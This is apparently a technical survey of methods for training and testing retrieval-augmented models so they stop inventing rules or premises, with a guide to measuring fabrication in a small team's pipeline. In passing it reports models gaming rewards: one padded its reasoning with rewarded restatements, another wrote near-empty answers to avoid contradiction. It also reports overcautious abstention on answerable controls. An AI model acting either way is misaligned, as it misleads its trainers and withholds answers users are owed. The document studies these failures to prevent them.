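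Atmakuru and Goyal found that rewarding a model only for correct answers can reinforce false statements in the reasoning that leads to them. The trained search agents Search-R1 and ZeroSearch have the same weakness. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied the problem in models that are given a passage to read. They call a sentence faithful if the passage supports it.

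On NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave faithful answers 67.4% of the time, but only 6% of its chains of thought were faithful throughout. Many of the unfaithful sentences had little to do with the answer, but even when the researchers counted only the sentences that most affected it, just 39.1% of the chains were faithful. Training this model on answers alone made its answers more faithful but its reasoning less faithful.

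To test whether such steps do harm when the answer is right, the researchers had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on them. The DeepSeek model gave unfaithful answers to 59% of these questions, and Qwen3-1.7B to 49%. These rates are inflated because the researchers chose, from five candidates for each case, the question that the model failed most often. The results still show that a false step that does no harm in one question can decide the answer to another.

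### A reward for every sentence

Nie and colleagues' method, FaithRL, scores each sentence of the reasoning separately. A small checking model called HHEM-2.1 compares the sentence with the passage, and the reward is

−1, if the final answer is wrong or the passage does not support the sentence

max(0, 1 − 0.2 × L) − r, otherwise

L counts how often the chain has restated the same earlier sentence, and r is a penalty for repeating strings of words. The total can't fall below −1.

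Here is a constructed trace for the offside question, with Law 11 in the model's prompt. The model misreads the throw-in exemption as an exception to the rule it invented, but still answers correctly.

| Sentence | Reward for the answer alone | Reward for each sentence |
|---|---|---|
| In the opponents' half, a player closer to the goal line than the ball and the second-last opponent is in an offside position. | 1 | 1 |
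| Offside applies to throw-ins in the attacking half, with some exceptions. | 1 | −1 |
| Receiving the ball directly from a throw-in is not an offence. | 1 | 1 |
| A player who receives the ball directly from a throw-in commits no offence. | 1 | 0.8 |
| Answer: The goal stands. | 1 | 1 |

An answer-only reward would reinforce the invented rule along with the rest of the reasoning. FaithRL penalises the rule and slightly lowers the reward for the fourth sentence because it repeats the third.

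The system also cuts the chain before the first unfaithful sentence and has the model continue from there. In the trace, it would keep the first sentence and generate a new second one. Training then compares two chains that are identical up to the invented rule.

This resampling seems to matter more than the formula. Training with resampling raised the DeepSeek model's average share of faithful answers across five question sets from 66.2% to 79.8%, while training without it raised the share to only 67.2%.

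The penalty for restating prevents a model from earning rewards by repeating facts without working towards an answer. When asked which film's director was born earlier, *Wild City*'s or *Codine*'s, a model in training filled its chain with restatements of who had directed which film. Nearly all of them were faithful and so earned rewards, but the chain never compared the two birth dates.

The researchers trained three models on 8,000 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. The table shows averages over the five test sets.

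| Model | Faithful answers, untrained | Answer-only training | FaithRL | F1, untrained | Answer-only training | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 66.2% | 77.3% | 79.8% | 44.9 | 38.7 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3% | 80.0% | 83.5% | 60.2 | 63.7 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1% | 81.8% | 91.5% | 69.3 | 69.9 | 73.7 |

FaithRL raised the faithfulness of the two Qwen3 models by only one or two points over their untrained versions. Its advantage over answer-only training was clearer, because answer-only training lowered Qwen3-1.7B's faithfulness by eight points.

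The training did not weaken any of the other abilities that the researchers tested in the DeepSeek model. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.6% to 85.8%, and it improved on harder mathematics and commonsense questions. The researchers did not test dialogue or tool use. Training took 26 to 33 GPU-hours per model, about as long as answer-only training.

FaithRL has an advantage when the passage doesn't address a claim, because it penalises any sentence the passage doesn't support. The invented rule against consecutive throw-ins would get −1 even though no law contradicts it. But the training passages were supposed to contain the evidence for every answer, and the whole chain gets −1 if the final answer is wrong. The model is therefore never rewarded for concluding that the passage doesn't settle the question. A developer would have to add questions for which that is the correct answer.

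### Stopping when a premise is missing

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) reward that conclusion in *Pause or Fabricate?*. To create incomplete problems, they removed a sentence containing a number from each of a set of mathematics problems and used a language model to confirm that the rest was unsolvable. Half of the training problems were incomplete and half were intact.

In one incomplete problem, the task is to add an integer's remainders on division by 3 and by 5, but all information about the integer has been removed. Before training, a model added up every possible remainder and answered 15, although those remainders add up to 13. It was told twice that this was wrong and gave the same answer each time.

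During training, the model has up to four turns. If it replies "insufficient information" to an incomplete problem, the system supplies the missing sentence and the model tries to solve the problem. If it answers straight away, the system tells it that the answer is wrong. With the basic rewards set to 1, an incomplete problem earns

0.3 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.7 × s

where n is the number of turns before the model stops to ask, and s is 1 if it then solves the problem and 0 otherwise. Asking at once and then solving the problem earns 1.0, and asking after one wrong attempt earns 0.85. On an intact problem, a correct answer earns 1 and an unnecessary request costs 2, so the model can't do well by always asking.

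The table shows results on 865 incomplete GSM8K problems. "Instruction" means the untrained model with a prompt warning that information might be missing.

| Model | Gap detected, untrained | Instruction | Trained | Solved, untrained | Instruction | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.6% | 45.7% | 90.8% | 1.8% | 21.0% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.0% | 81.5% | 88.0% | 20.6% | 54.9% | 73.5% |
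| Qwen3-0.6B | 24.2% | 79.2% | 84.6% | 16.0% | 44.6% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.6% | 88.9% | 96.5% | 41.3% | 66.7% | 72.8% |

For three of the four models, the instruction alone produced most of the improvement in detection. Training added more to the share of problems solved, and it made the biggest difference to Qwen2.5-1.5B, which responded least to the instruction. Some detections may have come only after the system rejected a first answer, which no ordinary user or search engine would do.

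The trained models did not become overcautious. In a test that mixed intact and incomplete problems, the 1.5B model found 86% of the gaps, up from 42%, and 96% of its requests were justified. Its accuracy on intact GSM8K problems also rose, from 52.0% to 69.7%. Qiu and colleagues suggest that learning to look for gaps makes a model reason more carefully. A simpler explanation is that half of the training consisted of ordinary mathematics problems.

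When a question leaves out a number, the user knows it and can supply it. But when a user asks about a throw-in, the question is complete and the model lacks a rule, which is in a rulebook if it exists. In a retrieval pipeline, the model would have to search for the rule instead of asking the user, and the search might find nothing.

One of the tests comes close to that situation. When the simulated user replied to requests with "I don't know" or something equally unhelpful, the untrained 1.5B model handled 62.5% of cases successfully and the trained one 86.7%. Training made almost no difference for the 3B model (89.1% against 89.5%). Training also improved detection on HotpotQA questions with a premise removed, so the habit carries over to factual questions to some extent.

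### Penalising only what the sources contradict

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses an even simpler reward. The model answers from memory, the system retrieves passages related to the answer, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, checks the answer for contradictions with them. The reward is 0 if any part of the answer contradicts the passages and 1 otherwise, so "I don't know" earns as much as a correct answer.

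The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on real user requests that called for factual answers. They measured the share of incorrect claims in long answers and the share of questions answered incorrectly in short ones.

| Model | Long answers, before | After | Short answers, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 66.2% | 37.7% | 68.7% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.9% | 37.5% | 60.6% | 27.6% |

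Most of the improvement on short questions came from abstaining. On PopQA, which asks about both famous and obscure subjects, the 8B model's wrong answers fell from about 712 to 268 per 1,000 questions, calculated from the published rates. Correct answers fell from about 204 to 180, and abstentions rose from 84 to 552. The model's biographies also made fewer claims, down from an average of 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

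Across ten tests of other abilities, including mathematics, coding and following instructions, the 8B model's average rose from 61.6 to 62.2 and the 4B model's fell from 58.7 to 58.2. The averages stayed stable partly because the researchers stopped training if any of the scores dropped by more than 10%. An alternative reward, based on the percentage of claims that sources supported, lowered the 8B model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 54.7 to 42.2, while the all-or-nothing reward lowered it only to 53.9.

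The all-or-nothing reward can also go wrong. When the training penalty for drifting too far from the original model was too weak, the model learned to write very short answers that contained little to contradict.

For invented rules, the main weakness is that the reward doesn't penalize a claim unless the retrieved text contradicts it. The false offside claim would earn 0 if the system retrieved the exemption in Law 11. The invented rule against consecutive throw-ins would earn 1, the same as admitting ignorance, because it contradicts nothing. CheckRLM's preference training has a similar weakness, because it teaches the checker not to mention when the sources don't address a claim. Chen and colleagues also dropped training requests for which they found fewer than three documents, so the model got little practice with poorly covered subjects.

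The method could still help a pipeline indirectly, because a model that has learned to write "I don't know" gives the system a clear signal to search.

### A planner that requests facts and never supplies them

Another option is to take the job of stating facts away from the model that plans. Kietkajornrit, Tarifi and Asgharbeygi (2026), in *Distilling Reasoning Without Knowledge*, trained Qwen3-8B to write only a plan. The plan contains a list of requests, each for a single fact or calculation, and a description of how to combine the results. Other components then do the rest:

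1. A search engine looks up each factual request.
2. An untrained copy of Qwen3-8B extracts a short answer from the search results, or carries out the calculation.
3. Another prompt to the untrained model combines the results, using only the retrieved facts, and states what is missing if they are insufficient.

The student learned to reproduce plans that GPT-5.2 had written for 1,596 questions. The plans contained no answers and no retrieved text, so the student had no new facts to memorise. Training needed only one GPU.

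The researchers tested the system on SEAL-0, the hardest part of the SealQA benchmark. Its creators revised each of the 111 questions until several strong models had repeatedly failed to answer it.

| System | Correct | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B reasoning without search | 1.8% | 159.9 seconds |
| Search with an untrained planner that reasons first | 3.6% | 107.9 seconds |
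| Search with an untrained planner that does not reason | 6.3% | 41.1 seconds |
| Search with the trained planner | 10.8% | 27.8 seconds |

The trained planner answered 12 questions correctly and the best untrained planner answered 7, but this difference could be due to chance. The evidence that training saved time is stronger. When the untrained planner reasoned first, it often wrote malformed plans or got stuck in loops. Any loss of other abilities from training would matter little, because the trained copy only plans. The researchers did not measure how many false premises the plans contained.

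A request can still presuppose an invented rule, as DEC's sub-questions can. For example, "Exceptions to offside for throw-ins in the attacking half" looks like a good request because it is short, covers one thing and contains no answer. Removing facts from the training plans does not remove the assumptions in a planner's questions.

GPT-5.2's instructions did address false premises by requiring the plan to first check anything in the question that might not exist. For "How long has Elon Musk been X Corp.'s CEO?", the example plan first looks up the company's CEO and compares the name with Musk's. But the system runs the plan's next search, for the date Musk became CEO, whatever the comparison shows. The last step limits the damage here by reporting a length of time only if the premise holds.

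That check covers only premises in the user's question. But if the planner invents the offside rule itself, nothing prompts it to check the rule. The instructions also forbid yes-or-no searches, which rules out the most useful question, "Does offside apply to throw-ins?" The search "offside law throw-in" would be allowed and presupposes much less.

The later components offer some protection, since the extraction prompt instructs the model to report any false premise that the search results reveal. That could work for offside, but the results would not reveal the false premise about consecutive throw-ins, and the system would depend on the last component to detect that the rule is missing.

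A developer could add a check in ordinary code that flags any important word in a request if the word appears in neither the user's question nor an earlier result. In the offside example, it would flag "exceptions" and "attacking half", and the system could search again without them. The check is untested and would also flag harmless synonyms.

### Practising with distracting passages

The oldest of these methods trains a model to read imperfect search results. In *RAFT* (retrieval-augmented fine-tuning), Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on questions paired with passages. Some questions came with one passage that contained the answer and four unhelpful ones, called distractors. For these questions, the target response contained step-by-step reasoning and quoted the useful passage word for word.

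On HotpotQA, the trained model scored 35.3%. The same model scored 4.4% when it was trained on questions and answers without passages and then tested with passages. The gap was much smaller on PubMedQA, at 73.3% against 71.6%. Some of the HotpotQA gain probably reflects the answer format, because the untrained model scored almost zero there.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately included some training examples that contained only distractors but still had the correct answer as the target, so that the model would memorise answers. That can work for a fixed collection of documents, but it also trains the model to state facts that its passages don't contain, which makes it a poor method for a model that invents rules.

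A more recent version changes the target answers. Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on the rulebooks of the Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre. In 30% of the examples, all the passages were distractors. GPT-4o-mini wrote the target answers and was instructed to say when the documents did not settle the question. Each model needed only 150 to 200 examples and one GPU.

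The researchers scored answers with RePASs, which runs from 0 to 1:

RePASs = (E − C + O + 1) / 3

E measures how well the passages support the answer, C measures how much they contradict it, and O measures what share the answer covers of the obligations stated in the passages. The table shows the scores on the rulebooks used for training and on Australian court cases, which the models had not trained on.

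| Model | Rulebooks, untrained | Trained | Court cases, untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.594 | 0.666 | 0.477 | 0.453 |
| Teuken 7B | 0.673 | 0.713 | 0.559 | 0.586 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.668 | 0.725 | 0.642 | 0.581 |

Training helped all three models on the rulebooks but harmed two of them on court cases, so a team with several kinds of documents may need to train separately for each. Without training, Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.725 when its prompt included a few worked examples, but the same examples lowered the other two models' scores. Two more models, with 8 and 12 billion parameters, could not be trained reliably.

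These gains don't show that the models invented fewer obligations. Without any passages, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B still scored 0.657, only 0.011 less than with them, although its answers misstated obligations and cited nothing. Vague answers can score well under the formula because they contradict little, a problem Deußer and colleagues acknowledge. The score also doesn't measure whether the models learned to abstain, which is the part of the method that matters most for preventing invented rules.

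Other recent work chooses better distractors. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) raised answer accuracy by up to 7.5% by training on passages chosen as especially likely to mislead a model. For the rule on consecutive throw-ins, a good distractor would be the real rule that the thrower may not touch the ball twice. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) describes taking the training passages from the same retriever the finished system uses, so that the model trains on the kind of retrieval errors it will encounter in use.

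*Where Does Robustness Live?* (2026) describes two related methods with different training signals. RetRobust trains on correct answers to questions with noisy passages, while InstructRAG has the model explain how the answer follows from the passages. *SimCRAFT* (2026) extends training with irrelevant material from question answering to multi-step planning. Multi-step planning is closer to the problem of search plans, although the paper is about analyzing satellite and aerial images.

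### With and without training

The version of RAFT that teaches abstention is the most practical starting point for a team with one rulebook and one GPU, because it needs only a few hundred examples. Some of those examples should pair a question about a nonexistent rule with passages about similar real rules. The target answer should be "the passages contain no such rule" only where the passages are complete. If the model already reads its passages but its reasoning strays from them, FaithRL addresses the fault more directly but requires a more complicated training run.

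The method in *Pause or Fabricate?* suits assistants whose users can supply missing information. The all-or-nothing reward suits models that often answer from memory, but it needs a 32-billion-parameter checker during training, and the researchers used eight data-centre GPUs. Training a separate planner makes sense when most failures in the logs begin with the queries.

A team that can't train a model can still use parts of these methods. Warning the model that information may be missing requires no training, and it raised detection from 28.0% to 81.5% for Qwen2.5-3B. The separate planner also works with a prompt alone, preferably with the model's reasoning switched off.

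A system can also use FaithRL's resampling at run time. When a checker finds an unsupported sentence, the system can delete it and everything after it, then have the model continue from what remains. During Qwen3-1.7B's training, 35% of the chains restarted this way contained an unfaithful sentence, compared with 65% of the original chains. A model without this training may do worse, so the system should check the new text too and stop after a few attempts.

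## Testing a pipeline for fabricated premises

Exact match scores only the final answer, so it can't show whether any of these changes reduces invented rules. A team has to examine the premises in the reasoning. Two people with one rulebook can do this if they choose the questions carefully.

### Choosing the questions

The questions should come from a domain with a complete rulebook, so that the team can establish that a rule doesn't exist. It helps to write them in pairs. One question tempts the model towards a rule from a similar domain, and the other is a control to which a real rule applies. For football, a pair might be:

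- **Tempting question.** "A team passes the ball from the opponents' half back into its own half. Should the referee stop play?" Basketball forbids this but football doesn't, so the answer is no.
- **Control.** "A defender deliberately kicks the ball to the team's own goalkeeper, who picks it up in the penalty area. Should the referee stop play?" The answer is yes, because this is a real offence.

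In some pairs, the team should instead ask "May play continue?" so that a model can't score well on the tempting questions by always answering no. The wording shouldn't suggest that a rule exists, since such wording encouraged inventions in *Phantom Guardrails*.

Control questions, where the correct answer is available, matter as much as questions that tempt the model to fabricate. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested models on 5,314 excerpts from US court opinions, each citing an earlier case. The model had to choose the earlier court's decision, or "holding", from five candidates or answer "none of these". In 1,670 of the excerpts, Demir had replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case. Qwen3-8B picked a wrong holding in only 21.8% of these, a lower rate than any of the ten commercially hosted models in the study. That result alone would make it look like the safest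 model, but it also answered "none" in 58.1% of the controls, where the correct holding was available.

The questions should cover obscure rules as well as famous ones. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), annotators judged 66.9% of references to precedents to be hallucinated, compared with 14.8% of references to laws. A test that used only well-known articles of a legal code would probably underestimate how often the pipeline fabricates premises.

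### Three retrieval conditions

The team runs every question with no retrieval, with ordinary retrieval and with oracle retrieval, using the same model and settings each time. The run without retrieval shows how often the model invents premises from memory. Ordinary retrieval shows how much the pipeline helps, and oracle retrieval shows how much a perfect search would help.

The oracle text has to be enough to answer the question, whereas in Pandey's test it only had to contain the words of the answer. No single sentence answers the halfway-line question, so its oracle text would be every section of the Laws that lists offences.

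These runs mix two effects, since a passage the model reads before reasoning may prevent a false premise, while a later passage can only correct one. To measure correction separately, the team can take a chain from the run without retrieval, cut it just after the false premise, insert a passage that refutes the premise, and let the model continue. Repeating this with a passage on the same topic that doesn't refute the premise shows how many corrections happen without a refutation. This test fills the gap left by the earlier studies and needs only a short script.

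### Logging and labelling

For each run, the team should log the reasoning, the queries in order, the identifier and rank of each passage, the exact text that entered the prompt, and the answer. The prompt text matters because some systems shorten or drop passages after retrieving them.

A person then lists the premises, one per row, including those assumed in a sub-question, and labels each one as supported, contradicted or unsupported by the collection as a whole.

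As with automatic checks, an unsupported rule counts as false only if the rulebook is complete and the person has read the relevant sections. The team should count other unsupported rules separately. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a position paper, argues that the source supporting a claim must also be from the right jurisdiction and date.

The main result is the share of chains with at least one fabricated premise. An average over steps, like Advani's reasoning score, can hide one invented rule among several sound steps. The labeller shouldn't know which retrieval condition a chain came from.

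### Finding the stage that failed

Each false premise belongs in the first row of this table that fits it.

| What the log and the collection show | What to improve |
|---|---|
| The user's question contains the premise | The check on the question |
| No passage in the collection contradicts the premise | The collection, or a check that uses its completeness |
| A passage contradicts it, but the search missed that passage | The query, if the user's own words find the passage; otherwise the retriever or the way the developer split the document |
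| The search found the passage, but the prompt left it out | The assembly of the prompt |
| The prompt contained the passage, but the premise stayed | The model's use of the passage, or the checker if there is one |
| The model corrected the premise, but the answer still relies on it | The final answering step |

For the fifth row, it is worth recording whether the model accepted the premise or merely bypassed it, as *PHRBENCH* does.

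When a model does correct a premise, the team can test whether the passage was responsible by removing it and running the question again. *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) used this method with Qwen3-8B on 200 HotpotQA questions. Removing one of the five retrieved passages, usually one that the model had reported using, lowered accuracy from 58.5% to 28.5%. Duplicating that passage instead left accuracy unchanged.

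If removing a passage changes nothing, the model may still have used it. For seven of the 51 questions where the search had found at least two supporting passages, removing either passage alone did no harm, but removing both did.

### A worked example

Suppose a team runs 1,000 questions with ordinary retrieval and gets these made-up results. For simplicity, no chain has more than one fabricated premise.

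| Stage | Chains | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 1,000 | |
| The model fabricates a premise | 250 | 25% |
| The search finds a contradicting passage | 150 | 60% |
| The model revises the premise | 60 | 40% |

The other 190 fabricated premises survive. In 100 cases the search found no contradicting passage, and in 90 it found one but the model kept the premise. These counts seem to make search the bigger problem, but improving it would help less than improving revision. If F is the number of fabricated premises, r the share for which the search finds a contradicting passage, and v the share of those that the model revises, then

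survivors = F × (1 − r × v)

| Change | Surviving premises |
|---|---|
| None | 190 |
| The search always finds a contradicting passage | 150 |
| The model always revises when the search finds one | 100 |
| The model fabricates half as many premises | 95 |

A perfect search would save only 40 premises, because the model would still ignore 60% of the passages. Each percentage point added to r saves one premise, and each point added to v saves 1.5. In general, raising the lower rate helps more. Reducing fabrication at the start helps even more here and also avoids misdirected searches.

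Even the figure for a perfect search may be too optimistic. Suppose 70 of the 100 missed cases concern rules that no passage contradicts, like the halfway-line rule. A better retriever could then find passages for at most 30 more premises, and the model would revise about 12 of them. The other 70 need a check that rejects a rule because the rulebook is complete and doesn't contain it.

Results on the controls, the chains with no fabricated premise, can change the decision again. Suppose a stricter prompt raises the number of revisions from 60 to 90 but also makes the model reject a real rule in 5% of the 750 controls. The prompt would remove 30 errors and add about 38.

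### How many questions to run

Small tests give wide ranges. If 15 of 60 chains contain a fabricated premise, the observed rate is 25%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 37%. A result of 0 in 60 still allows a true rate of about 5%, because at that rate a team would see 60 clean chains in a row nearly one time in 20. (The figure of 6% given earlier for the board-game experiment comes from a slightly stricter convention.)

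To compare two versions of a pipeline, a team can estimate the number of questions needed for each version with

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Telling 25% from 10% takes about 100 questions per version. Telling 25% from 20% takes about 1,100, which is probably too many for a small team to label by hand.

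Running both versions on the same questions usually helps, because the team can then look only at questions where the outcome changed. If a new prompt removes fabricated premises from 12 chains and introduces them in 3 others, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time.

Repeating a question adds less information than a new question would. For m runs of each question, the effective sample size is roughly

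total runs / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same question. Twenty questions run five times each make 100 runs, but if ρ is 0.5 they are worth only about 33 separate questions.

Later stages are harder to measure because fewer chains reach them. At the rates in the worked example, 100 questions would produce 25 fabricated premises, of which 15 would meet a contradicting passage and 6 would be revised. The confidence interval for 6 out of 15 is about 20% to 64%, too wide to show whether revision is the weak stage. Inserting a refuting passage after every fabricated premise, as described above, allows revision to be measured on all 25 chains.

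### What full-trajectory benchmarks add

Public benchmarks can't replace a test on a team's own documents, but they show which errors to look for. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, built DeepHalluBench, a set of 100 queries for research agents, which plan, search repeatedly and write a report. They split each run into individual actions and claims, and sorted the errors into four groups:

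- **Propagation.** A planned action builds on an earlier hallucinated claim.
- **Intent.** The plan misreads the request or leaves out one of its conditions.
- **Noise-induced.** The agent finds useful evidence and neglects it.
- **Grounding.** The sources don't support a claim, or the agent cites the wrong source for it.

Propagation is the closest match to an invented rule that shapes a search plan. It affected only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned actions in the five agents whose plans were visible. But runs can be long, averaging about 155 actions in a separate sample that the researchers checked by hand. At Gemini's rate of 1.1%, a run of that length would contain nearly two actions based on hallucinated claims.

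Omissions were a much more common planning error. The agents neglected between 4% and 28% of the conditions in the requests, while at most 4% of their actions departed from what the user wanted. A developer who checks a plan only for invented rules would miss omitted conditions.

In the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors linked to later errors occurred in the first third of the run. This supports checking early premises first. However, many of the links came from testing whether one claim implied another, which doesn't prove that the first error caused the second.

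DeepHalluBench also includes 25 questions with short answers and 25 that became unanswerable after the researchers changed a detail. Salesforce's open-source agent correctly rejected 80% of the unanswerable questions, but got none of the answerable ones right. Gemini rejected none of the unanswerable questions and answered 12% of the others correctly. OpenAI's agent scored 28% on both kinds. As with Qwen3-8B on court holdings, a test with only one kind of question would have been misleading.

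*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested legal agents on 3,414 questions about Chinese law. It distinguishes 19 kinds of legal error and 8 kinds of error in the agent's process, such as misreading what a search tool returned. The legal errors include inventing a source (such as "Article 1300" of a civil code that has only 1,260 articles), citing a real article for something it doesn't cover, and leaving out an exception that decides the case.

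Of the 18 systems, the best made at least one error in 89.0% of its runs and the worst in 98.7%. An agent built on Qwen3-4B made at least one error in 92.4% of its runs. Even among runs with a correct final answer, on average 68% contained a legal error and 37% contained a process error.

These rates don't describe ordinary use. Zhou and colleagues kept a multiple-choice question only if six other models had failed it on all four attempts, and Zhan and colleagues chose most of their queries because two other agents had hallucinated on them. Counting runs with any error also hides differences between systems when nearly every run has one. Counting one specific error, such as an invented rule that affects the answer, is more useful for a small team.

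### Invented rules in legal research

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three commercial legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that search legal databases before answering. The researchers fixed a set of 202 questions in advance, including 22 with false premises, and reviewed the answers by hand. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, although their makers had advertised retrieval as a way to avoid or nearly eliminate hallucinations.

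In one answer, Thomson Reuters's Westlaw tool attributed a statement about deadlines to a nonexistent paragraph of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure. A Supreme Court decision on a related provision suggests the statement is also wrong.

Magesh and colleagues used a scoring method worth copying. They judged separately whether an answer was correct and whether its sources supported it. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it made a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim. On false-premise questions, a refusal that mentioned finding no relevant sources counted as correct. They also reported incomplete answers, which is useful because a tool that often fails to answer can have a low hallucination rate and still not be much use. More than 60% of the replies from Ask Practical Law AI were incomplete.

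Those results are for products from the first half of 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version soon afterwards. More recent reports suggest the problem has continued. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a US public defender describes asking such tools about temporary insanity in Missouri and getting a plausible answer that cited a real case which didn't support it.

According to Demir, a public database listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. These counts depend on how many people use AI and how many errors courts notice, so they don't measure how often the tools fail. In 933 of the matters, someone had cited a real authority for a point it didn't support, so checking that the source exists would not have caught that error.

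*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) comes closest to the setting that matters here, in which a small model answers from a whole rulebook. The study used 317 questions across the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, and a national civil code in French. The table shows the percentage of answers with at least one hallucinated claim (unsupported or contradicted) and the percentage with at least one contradicted claim.

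| Model and search | GDPR, any | GDPR, contradicted | Civil code, any | Civil code, contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, keyword | 29.5 | 20.8 | 45.8 | 24.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, embedding | 48.3 | 24.1 | 32.1 | 27.9 |
| GPT-5, keyword | 20.1 | 10.7 | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| GPT-5, embedding | 36.2 | 5.3 | 22.0 | 20.8 |

The small model did worse in every column, but some of the figures seem inconsistent. A contradicted claim is one kind of hallucinated claim, so the "contradicted" rate should never be higher than the "any" rate. For GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, it is twice as high, and the same problem affects 5 of the 16 comparisons in the full results. The two measures may have used different reference texts.

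A legal expert wrote 26 questions about the GDPR that each contain a false premise. One asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many systems answered as though it did. Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated in 14 of its 26 answers with keyword search and in 8 with embedding search. On questions about the civil code, it hallucinated less with keyword search. With so few questions, chance could explain both differences.

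### Language models as graders

Labelling by hand is slow. Zhan and colleagues' annotators spent 10 to 20 seconds on each action or claim. If the team runs 200 questions under three conditions and each chain contains three premises, it has 1,800 premises to label. That would take 5 to 10 hours at the annotators' speed, and considerably longer if each premise requires a search through a rulebook. A language model can do most of the labelling, but the team has to measure the model's errors first.

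Zhan and colleagues' automatic grader was 95.2% accurate on FEVER's general claims and 87.3% on a set of scientific ones. However, they merged "refuted" and "not enough info" into a single label, so these scores don't measure whether the grader can distinguish a premise the sources contradict from one they don't address. Its instructions also favour "supported" in ambiguous cases, which could lead it to mark some invented rules as supported.

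When two annotators first checked the grader on 20 runs, they found discrepancies in 71% of the items they reviewed. The researchers revised the prompts, and the figure fell to 46% in the second round and 4% in the third. The annotators seem to have used the same 20 runs each time, so the rate on new runs is probably higher than 4%. A team should expect to revise its grading prompt several times and then test the final version on chains not used in the revisions.

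In LexAgentHallu, the automatic judge agreed with legal experts on 86.9% of decisions, while the experts agreed with one another on 95.1%. False alarms add up across error types. If the judge wrongly flagged each of the 19 kinds of legal error 5% of the time, independently, it would find at least one error in 62% of flawless runs. False alarms at that rate can't explain most of the benchmark's results, since the systems triggered 26% to 36% of the legal error types on average. But they make the share of runs with at least one error less trustworthy than the average share of error types triggered.

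An imperfect grader also makes improvements look smaller. Suppose it detects 85% of the chains with a fabricated premise and wrongly flags 10% of the others. A true fall from 25% to 10% would then appear as a fall from about 29% to 17.5%. Detecting that smaller difference takes about 220 questions per version instead of 100. The team can correct the estimates with

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

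after measuring the last two rates on chains that people have labelled. The correction removes the bias but doesn't restore the lost precision.

Comparing two graders' labels can show which ones people should check. Demir tested a similar arrangement for answers about court holdings, accepting an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only when a much cheaper model chose the same option. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of questions, while unnecessary human reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. A team could likewise read every chain where the two graders disagree. It should also read a random sample of the chains where they agree, because both graders may have learned the same false rule.
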